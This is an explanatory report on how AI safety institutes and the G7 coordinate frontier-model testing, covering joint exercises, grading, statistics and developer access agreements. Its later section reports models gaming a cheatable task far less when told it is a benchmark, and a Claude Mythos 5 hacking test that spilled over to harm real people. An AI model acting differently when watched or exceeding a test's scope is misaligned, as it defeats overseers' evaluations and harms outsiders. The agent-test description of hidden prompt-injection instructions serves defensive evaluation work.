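# How allied governments coordinate safety reviews of frontier AI models through the network of AI safety institutes and the G7

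## The institutes, their network and the G7

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Since late 2023, about a dozen governments, counting the European Union as one, have set up public bodies to test these models and tell ministers what they can do. This report calls all of these bodies institutes, though their official names vary (safety institute, security institute, centre, office). An international network of institutes (the Network) has ten members. Ministers and leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), an informal group of wealthy nations, also discuss frontier models. The Network and the G7 share some but not all members, and neither can order a company or a member government to do anything.

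### What an institute does

Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, and Japan soon followed. The think tank IAPS found in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that all three are technical government bodies that deal with the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general and have no regulatory powers.

The institutes' central job is evaluation. Testers often deliberately weaken a model's safeguards, give it software tools and leave it connected to the open internet, because these conditions may reveal abilities that ordinary testing would miss. Tech Policy Press pointed out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that such tests can also have unintended effects in the real world.

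Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. If testers find a problem at this stage, the developer can still add safeguards, warn the makers of vulnerable software or hold the model back. After release, the same finding mostly helps people defend themselves.

A test result describes what a model can do but doesn't determine whether it may be released or used. A release decision determines whether and when a model becomes available, and an access decision determines who may use it, for example by nationality, country or company. All three were involved in the case of Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic warned that the model could uncover vulnerabilities in operating systems and chose to delay its release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluated the model in April and showed that it could exploit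 security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The German government at first had no access to the model, as Newswav reported in *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, and so had no test result.

France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to start by identifying which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice. The advice is sensible, but it also exposes a weakness in the whole arrangement, because the people who run the tests seldom make the decisions.

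### From Seoul to San Diego

The Network originated in a commitment made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU agreed on the "Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science", which committed them to work towards a network of publicly backed institutes, as DigiWorld reported in *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*. Germany endorsed the statement, though it had no institute at the time.

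The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The US institute, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was the first chair. The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They adopted a mission statement built around safety and aimed for "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations" (NIST, 2024). They chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. They also announced a first joint test, a shared basis for assessing risk and, with several philanthropies, more than $11 million for research on synthetic content such as faked images.

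The United States hoped that the Network would harmonise methods and keep members from duplicating each other's work. The fullest form of such cooperation would be mutual reliance, in which one government accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. The members did not agree to mutual reliance in San Francisco.

Over the next year, the British and US governments, which had started the movement, dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a focus on national security, as UKTN noted in *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In San Diego in December 2025, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United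 Kingdom became its coordinator. The news service MLex reported the Network's new name in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

The network's stated aims changed with its name. The UK government now described the purpose as a common scientific grounding and "internationally recognised approaches" to finding out what advanced AI can do, and it linked the work to public trust, adoption and growth. Testing, one of four areas in 2024, had become nearly the whole programme. Risk mitigation, a common approach to safety and the inclusion of poorer countries were no longer headline aims. The United States added a purpose of its own. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian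 influence", and that it will advocate for US interests in the network.

The change may affect testers less than it seems to, because evaluation was the Network's most concrete work from the start. It matters more to anyone who hoped the Network would become a place where governments discuss what to do about a dangerous model. A group devoted to measurement science can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without having a view on whether the model should be sold, or to whom. Even under the Network's old name, though, members had not promised to warn one another before restricting a model.

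### What the G7 is

The G7 consists of the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. The EU attends every summit but is not one of the seven and never holds the presidency, as Malay Mail (2026) explains. The group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026). It therefore has no inspectors and no legal power to inspect AI companies. The leaders' agreements take effect only when each government acts on them at home.

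The G7 is an informal group, but it can still create lasting institutions. The French ministry credits it with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Both began as political agreements and became organizations that operate outside the summits.

The G7 has no secretariat, so much depends on the country that holds the presidency, which rotates every year. That country hosts the summit, organises the ministerial and technical meetings, pays for the work and decides which outside countries to invite. It also "defines its broad priorities" (Banque de France, 2026). The G7's treatment of AI has changed with the presidency. Under Italy in 2024, the group adopted a mechanism to certify AI companies and other organisations that apply its voluntary code of conduct. Under Canada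 in 2025, the leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity, which focused on adoption by businesses, especially small ones. France, which holds the presidency in 2026, made global economic imbalances its first priority and gave digital matters one of seven ministerial tracks.

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto notes that Washington will also host the G20 summit in December 2026, and that the two roles give the Trump administration considerable authority over agendas and formats. Allies who want to discuss US limits on AI models at the G7 will need the United States to put the subject on the agenda.

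### Who belongs where, and with what powers

| Member | Network | G7 | Institute | Host | Legal powers over AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None of its own; works on voluntary standards |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None |
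| Canada | Yes | Yes | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None |
| France | Yes | Yes | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | None |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry (as of 2024) | None (as of 2024) |
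| European Union | Yes | Attends, outside the seven | AI Office | European Commission | Inspections and fines, since 2 August 2026 |
| Australia | Yes | No | Australian AI Safety Institute, not yet complete in May 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None announced |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Korea AI Safety Institute | A state research institute under the science ministry (as of 2024) | None (as of 2024) |
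| Singapore | Yes | No | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, with the media and communications authority | None |
| Kenya | Yes | No | Official name unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Germany | Through the EU | Yes | German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI), announced in August 2026 | Digital and interior ministries | None |
| Italy | Through the EU | Yes | No separate institute; two existing agencies, ACN and AgID | Prime minister's office | Inspections and sanctions for ACN, under draft decrees of June 2026 |

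The EU "never used the word institute", according to the comparison site veda.ng, and instead built the AI Office, which has inspection powers and a schedule of fines. Those powers began on 2 August 2026. Every other body in the Network whose powers are clear relies on persuasion and expertise.

The institutes' lack of powers is largely deliberate. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) explains that an institute needs confidential access to unreleased models, and that a developer will hesitate to grant it if the findings might reach a regulator. The paper raises a concern that the new German institute is starting out inside two authorities with enforcement powers, the cybersecurity office (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. The agency could in principle ask the European Commission to act against a developer because of what the developer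 had shown the institute in confidence. The paper therefore suggests that the institute should pass only general findings, and no developer's secrets, to those two bodies. The drawback of having no powers is that an institute cannot demand a model and has to wait for a developer to offer access.

The institutes differ almost as much in funding as they do in law. UK AISI has £66 million a year, according to Pralle and colleagues. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists CA$50 million over five years for Canada's institute, less than a tenth of the British sum per year. Singapore built on a research centre that received $37 million in set-up funding in 2022, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. The ten institutes are members on equal terms, but they may not all be able to examine a frontier model in depth.

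Four Network members, Australia, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, are not in the G7. Singapore's experts helped lead the first joint test, alongside American and British experts. An agreement among only the G7 countries to consult each other would leave out all four, unless the presidency invited them, as Canada invited Australia and South Korea to the 2025 summit. Germany and Italy are in the G7 but have no seats of their own in the Network, where the AI Office represents the EU as a whole.

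It is unclear how much the EU's seat helps Germany or Italy. National security remains each member state's responsibility, as Pralle and colleagues note. The AI Office supervises developers' duties across the EU, under a law that defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market. A model that threatened German power stations in particular would concern the German government more directly than the AI Office.

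Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI safety institute, and the government announced its establishment in Berlin on 31 August. Joint statements with Britain, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, and with France indicate that it is meant to join the international group of institutes. Under a separate agreement, which Telecompaper covered in *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*, the German institute will cooperate with France's INESIA. However, when the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, UK AISI still listed the same ten members as in 2024.

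Italy, by contrast, is giving AI oversight to existing agencies. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the cybersecurity agency ACN is to supervise the market, with powers to inspect and impose sanctions, while the digital agency AgID designates the bodies that certify AI systems. These arrangements were still in draft in June 2026, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Italian government gives initial approval to national implementing decrees* (2026). They equip Italy to apply the EU's AI law but provide no dedicated body for testing frontier models.

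Bilateral ties have also grown outside Europe. The Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Britain in May to share information about emerging capabilities and conduct joint research. Such agreements let a young institute learn from an experienced one without waiting for ten members to agree. They also make UK AISI the hub for several partners, and it in turn depends on foreign companies for many of the models it tests.

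### Why one government's decision reaches all the others

Most of the leading models come from companies in the United States. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, proposed that Britain work on AI security with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada, to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. China belongs to neither the Network nor the G7, so the imbalance among the allies is between the United States and everyone else. Even an ally with excellent testers can't test a model that a US company, or the US government, withholds from other countries. Pralle and colleagues conclude that Germany's ability to anticipate frontier risks will depend substantially on what partner institutions abroad are willing to share until its own institute reaches full strength.

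The dependence is legal as well as practical. US companies must obey US law, and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also administers export controls. In June 2026 a US order cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. No other member of either group has a comparable power. The EU's AI Office can inspect and fine an American company over the models it offers in Europe, but it cannot make that company keep serving Europeans if the US government orders it to stop.

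## Joint tests and shared methods

In a joint test, several institutes run the same or similar tests on the same AI model and compare the results. Members of the Network have published three such exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of safeguards in ten languages in February 2025 and a test of AI agents in July 2025. The institutes treated all three mainly as practice, to learn whether different governments would get the same answer from the same model. In the pilot, their answers at first differed.

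The joint tests are the Network's main public evidence on whether testers in different countries would reach similar findings about the same model. This affects how far allies can depend on one another. Suppose the American institute tests a model and passes its findings to Germany, whose own testers have never had access to the model. The German government can use the findings only if it has reason to think its own testers would have found much the same.

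| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | 20 November 2024 | 10 February 2025 | 17 July 2025 |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore for data leakage and fraud, United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two in each strand, names withheld |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | 699 prompts in ten languages (fewer in some) | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, plus two hacking benchmarks |
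| Participants | Three members ran the tests, others advised | Nine members, without the United States | Nine members, without the United States |

### From choosing a model to publishing the results

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) documents the multilingual exercise from start to finish. The exercise is the clearest example of how the institutes work together.

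The members first chose two models that everyone was free to run, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Google's Gemma 2 (27B). Both are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The published results refer to them only as "Model A" and "Model B", so readers can't tell which developer's safeguards did better.

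Singapore's institute led the work, prepared the test and ran it. The others mainly supplied language skills, each covering one to three languages. Canada's institute, for instance, handled Cantonese.

Members started with 699 English prompts from three public collections, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). They translated the prompts into nine other languages, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. This laborious process produced more than 6,000 new prompts. The Canadian team found that machine translation into Cantonese kept drifting into Mandarin and needed heavy editing. For some languages, members completed only part of the set.

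Singapore then ran the prompts in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups to see whether that changed the answers. Three runs in English and two in Japanese gave similar enough results that the team based its final figures on a single run per language. Vij and colleagues list this as a limitation and recommend several runs in future.

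A third AI model graded the answers, marking each as acceptable or unacceptable and noting whether the tested model had refused. People at the institutes also graded them, following a guide from Singapore, and their verdict counted when they disagreed with the AI judge. They discussed borderline cases as they went and added a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither category. Singapore then compared the results across languages, the other members commented, and the Network published a first account, Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

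On average, people judged 85.1% of Model A's answers acceptable and 73.7% of Model B's. Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, though no language fell more than about 10 to 15% behind. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of those prompts. But on privacy, both models scored lower in English than in their best other language, Model A by about 8 points and Model B by about 14.

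A government therefore has a reason to want tests in its own language even when it fully trusts the foreign institute that ran the English ones. No member could easily have covered ten languages alone, and that coverage may be the most useful result of the Network's breadth.

### Why the institutes got different results

The pilot is the only exercise in which three institutes separately ran the same benchmarks and published their scores side by side. Between October and November 2024, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and met weekly to compare notes. They knew that two of their benchmarks were too easy to reveal anything new about the model, but chose them because the aim was to learn about the testing process, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*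 (2024).

One of the easy benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The model still scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to their limits on the length of the model's answers and their software rules for picking out the final answer. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

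The American and British scores still differed by 1.6 points. If the margins the two teams published (0.5 and 0.6 points) are standard errors, the difference is about twice what chance alone would typically produce, which is borderline statistically significant. It is too small to matter for any policy decision.

The teams' scores differed more on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and debugging could not close the gap. The American team refined its instructions and had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7. Singapore's team gave basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5. The British team gave basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3. None of the teams had made a mistake. The American figure is an estimate of what the model can do with careful handling, while the British one is closer to what it does when somebody simply asks. Officials comparing the two scores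 without knowing this could easily conclude that one institute was less competent.

In the multilingual exercise, the AI judge and the human annotators also disagreed over grading. They differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. They usually disagreed when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the answer because it was factual and carried a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the act.

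Some differences came from national law. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that this copyright expired in Canada in January 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether the model would help someone break the law there. Better statistics will not resolve such differences, because the same answer can be a failure in one country and acceptable in another.

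### Testing agents

AI agents plan, use software tools and carry out tasks over many steps. They are harder to test than chatbots because testers have to build an environment for them to act in. The Network tried to learn how to test agents in its third exercise, which Korea AISI dates to between April and July 2025. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan as a third leader of the exercise.

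For the fraud and leakage strand, the members collected 156 tasks and translated them from English into eight languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that many of the tasks began as questions for chatbots, which the teams rewrote as instructions, for example by changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". Kenya's team wrote ten new fraud tasks. All the tools were simulated, so an agent that sent a password to a stranger did no real damage.

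The tasks were of three kinds. In some, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to someone else. The rest were innocent requests that were easy to handle badly, like posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

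The members tested one large closed-weight model, whose developer keeps the parameters private, and one smaller open-weight model. The large model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages and the small one 23%. These pass rates reflect both safety and competence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of attempts at harmless tasks failed for one of these reasons. Each model's score in any one language comes from a single run of 156 tasks, so a difference of two points between languages is about three tasks. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact scores.

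AI judges did worse at grading agents than at grading chatbots. One disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% of cases and the other on about 28%. They were too lenient in most languages. When an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask the user a question, the human annotators marked it as a failure because it had already begun to comply, while some AI judges passed it. Since the multilingual exercise, the institutes had started keeping the AI judges' marks out of the main annotation sheet so that they would not sway the human annotators.

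France and South Korea added their own experiments. The standard instructions asked the AI judge to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, so the French team wrote a version without that step. The Korean team varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. It ran the large model five times at each of eleven settings and found no significant effect on safety.

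Temperature did matter for one model in the cybersecurity strand. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran these tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They gave two open-source models hacking problems from two public benchmarks, with ten attempts at each problem and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other barely reacted. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Fixing one setting for every model therefore isn't enough to make a comparison fair, because a setting that is harmless for one model may handicap another.

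Five members then divided up the transcripts for analysis and found faults in the test itself. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the models ran into bugs in the simulated computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have lowered the scores. This is worrying in a security test because lower scores can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

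### What the exercises left out

No fourth joint test appears to have followed. The reports on languages and agents came out again in January 2026 as research papers describing the same tests. When the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, members presented guidance and several papers, and the UK AI Security Institute announced no new exercise in its account of the meeting.

None of the three exercises is known to have used an unreleased model. Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were available to anyone. The members did not name the models in the agent exercise, but those in the cybersecurity strand were open-source. For the closed-weight model in the fraud strand, Seah and colleagues cited the developer's statement about its languages, which suggests the model was already on the market.

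The institutes have therefore tested together as a network only under easy conditions, on released models that don't have to be kept confidential and whose launch a wrong result can't delay. Before release, confidentiality and wrong results would both become serious problems, and the institutes would also need to get access to the model. A developer with a finished product is also unlikely to wait three months while nine members translate tasks and mark the answers.

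The other gap is that the United States appears not to have taken part in the second and third exercises. The American institute helped to lead the pilot, but the reports on the later two exercises list nine participating members and omit it without giving a reason. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the same nine for the multilingual exercise. Japan AISI's notice about the two reports mentions ten participating countries, but this is probably loose wording, since ten is the Network's total membership.

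CAISI still takes part in the work on methods. It hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, and NIST wrote that the consensus reached there reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. CAISI and UK AISI have also written a joint paper on how to analyse test logs. But agreeing on a method doesn't show that two teams will get the same result with it. Most leading models come from US companies, so allies would most like to use American results. The Network's last published comparison of American results with anyone else's dates from November 2024 and covered school mathematics and reading comprehension.

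### The methods agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight areas of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Each one addresses a problem that had come up in the joint tests.

| What the members agreed | A problem from the joint tests |
|---|---|
| Set clear objectives before testing | Three teams measured different things with the same reading benchmark |
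| Report methods openly enough for others to repeat the test | Different answer limits lowered Singapore's mathematics score |
| Fit the settings to the purpose of the test | A higher temperature weakened one hacking agent but not the other |
| Check quality, for instance by reading transcripts | Simulated computers had bugs |
| Describe each evaluation separately | Overall pass rates combined fraud with data leakage |
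| Make the main findings clear to non-specialists | A "failed" task could mean harm or mere incompetence |
| State uncertainty and make the tests realistic | Most figures came from single runs with simulated tools |
| Consider different languages and cultures | A copyright prompt made no sense under Canadian law |

The members also listed five questions on which they had not agreed: whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm, what evaluators should do first when money and staff are short, how much they should disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system with its tools and filters rather than the model alone.

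By July, members had written papers on three of the five. France's institute wrote about priorities, and Singapore's wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but should not publish questions about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats, or the tricks that got past a model's safeguards. Publishing them could help attackers, and developers might end up training future models on the questions, which would spoil the test.

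That rule is reasonable for publication, but it makes the most sensitive results, which allied governments most need to check, the hardest to check from outside.

The Network, which abbreviates its name as NAAIMES, published its first full guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), at the same time as the Seoul meeting. The document is mainly for outside testers who assess models for businesses and governments. Much of its advice would have helped the pilot teams.

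The guidance treats scoring and prompting separately, which the pilot teams had to separate after the fact. When institutes compare models, they should always score the answers with the same criteria and the same graders. But if they want to find out what each model can do at its best, they may need to prompt each one differently, because a prompt that suits one model may hide the abilities of another.

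The Network suggests that testers try out ideas on two to five questions, tune their prompts on 70 to 80% of the set and hold back the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported score, so that they don't fit their method to the questions on which they report. Testers should also save complete logs and record the model version, the company that hosted it, the settings and whether the safeguards were on. The hosting company matters because two providers can serve nominally the same model with different capabilities.

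The document also endorses preregistration, in which testers agree on their experiments and draft the report before they start work on the model. The pilot teams had discussed this in 2024. With preregistration, everyone would have known in advance that the teams were measuring different things on the reading benchmark, though it would not have prevented the gap.

However, the guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capability, that somebody else has already designed. The Network excluded attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. The agreed methods therefore fit the pilot fairly well but do not cover most of what members tested in the two later exercises. Members have said they will turn to agents next.

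### What mutual reliance would take

Whether governments can accept one another's results depends partly on trust and law, but there is also a scientific problem, which an invented example can illustrate.

Two hypothetical institutes test the same model with the same method, running 200 trials each. One records 8 failures (4%) and the other records 16 (8%). An official who sees that the second rate is twice the first might suspect that one team made a mistake.

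The difference is 4 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 200), or about 2.4 points. Multiplying the unrounded standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 8.6 points. Because that interval includes zero, the results do not show a real disagreement.

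These results don't show agreement either, since they are also consistent with a true difference of 8 points. If the true rates were 4% and 8%, each institute would need about 550 independent trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the 200 trials consisted of 20 tasks with ten attempts each, attempts at the same task would tend to succeed or fail together, and the uncertainty would be larger. In the cybersecurity strand, which also used repeated attempts, the institutes chose a statistical model that accounts for this grouping.

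If both governments in the example had agreed to act on any failure rate above 5%, one would act and the other would not, although their evidence is compatible. They would do better to combine their results. If the methods were the same, the two institutes together would have 24 failures in 400 trials, a rate of 6% with an interval from about 3.7% to 8.3%. Both governments would then be working from the same estimate, although neither could be sure that the true rate was above 5%.

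Running more trials reduces only random error. It would not have corrected Singapore's first mathematics score, which was low because of how the team had set up the test. To learn how large such setup errors usually are, the institutes would have to regularly run the same test on the same reference model and publish the spread of their results, as laboratories in other fields routinely do. The Network has come close to this only once, with three members and easy benchmarks. It would also have to decide in advance how large a difference counts as a disagreement and what to do when one occurs.

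A government that relies on a foreign test also needs to know that the tested model is the one its citizens will use. The best-practice document already recommends that testers record the version, the host and the state of the safeguards. For governments to rely on each other's tests, someone would have to confirm these details again when the product goes on sale and decide which changes require a new test.

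In the pilot, the teams found the cause of their disagreement only because they could read each other's code and transcripts. A partner that receives a score without the logs cannot check it. For tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, governments would need a confidential way to share the material that the Canadian paper rightly says they should not publish.

The largest addition would be guidance on the tests that matter most for security, those of agents and safeguards, along with some agreement on what can be concluded from the results, for example that a model can break into a certain kind of network without human help. Governments could still disagree about whether to allow the model.

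The institutes probably should not aim to rely fully on one another's findings for everything they test. A finding that a model can exploit a particular software flaw should hold in every country that uses the software. A finding that its safeguards work in English is much less useful to the Japanese government, and a finding about copyright may not apply in another country at all. The Network could start with a few technical capabilities, where the case for mutual reliance is strongest, and leave tests that depend on language or law to each member.

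### When a model suspects a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in ordinary use. The 2025 agent exercise gave small signs that this may not always be true. In the English tasks, Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases in which the larger model appeared aware of being in a simulation, and five for the smaller one. One agent created a false identity as instructed and added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

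By the end of 2026, awareness of possibly being tested was normal in at least one leading model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, presents new findings from its pre-deployment testing. In one of the tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

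A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is or act on the idea. Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, reviewers looked for signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. They found strong signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures don't show how the behaviour changed or by how much, which is the information needed to correct a test result for the effect.

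A small outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gives an idea of how big the effect could be. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it involved one artificial task, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is far larger than the gap in the invented example above. Two institutes could use identical methods and get very different results because one test environment looked slightly more like a test.

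Experts with access to the same evidence can disagree about how a model's awareness of being tested has affected its behaviour. During a UK AISI hacking test, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that this happened in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic and UK AISI each investigated, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested, and whether a government should trust the newer models depends largely on which it is.

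A model's awareness that it is being tested makes some results more doubtful than others. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has the skill to do so, whatever it believed at the time. Bad behaviour also remains informative. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the British incident in simulations. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real.

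Shared results are less useful when they show good behaviour. If a partner institute reports that a model refused every harmful request, but the model suspected a test nearly every time, the result is weak evidence of how the model will behave with customers. Repeating the test at a second institute won't help much if its environment is just as recognisable, because both results will be wrong in the same direction. Standard methods could make this worse. As institutes copy one another's tests more closely, the tests may become easier to recognise, and agreement between the results would then be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

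In its guidance, the Network already tells testers to report any awareness of being tested that a model expresses and to discuss how it might affect the results. It also warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so, and that researchers don't yet know how to measure this. For governments to rely on each other's results, institutes would also need to run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, then share both results. If the results differed widely, the partner government would have reason not to rely on the more reassuring one. A small difference would be encouraging, though it could also mean that the model recognised the test in both versions.

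## Access to unreleased models and exchange of findings

An institute can run these tests on an unreleased model only after the developer shares it. In the Network, only the EU has legal powers it could use to press for access, and those powers are new. The other members depend on voluntary agreements with developers, of which the American and British institutes' are the best documented.

### What developers agree to

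On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before and after public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may also supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

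CAISI is the US government's main point of contact for companies on testing. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* notes that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the US AI Action Plan. The terms of access can therefore change with the government's priorities, even though the agreements are voluntary.

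Testers can get access to much more than a chat interface. By September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had given the American and British institutes access to models, classifiers and training data, CyberScoop reported. Classifiers are filters that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. A tester who can examine them separately from the model can see whether an attack got past the model, the filter or both, so the developer knows what to fix.

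UK AISI says its safeguards work is meant to inform governments about risks and help developers strengthen their systems. Developers need the technical details of the findings, such as the exact prompts that got past a filter, while ministers mostly need to know what malicious users could do with the model and how sure the testers are.

No minimum testing period is publicly known. The developer decides when a version is ready to show the institute and when to launch it, which determines how long the institute has to test it before launch. A short period favours tests that the institute has already built.

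The confidentiality terms also appear to be unpublished, so outsiders can only partly work out what an institute may share with another government. The model, its training data and the design of its safeguards belong to the developer, and an institute would presumably need permission to share them. A finding such as "this model can take over a simulated company network" is the institute's own work, but before launch it reveals how capable an unannounced product is, which competitors and investors would like to know. The US government may also limit what CAISI can tell foreign governments.

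Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with CAISI and UK AISI on the same day, both covering tests of the company's frontier models and their safeguards. If both institutes receive material directly from the developer, neither has to send it to the other, and they can probably discuss it more freely. But a developer has to negotiate each agreement separately and may not think a tenth is worth the effort.

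### Britain and the United States

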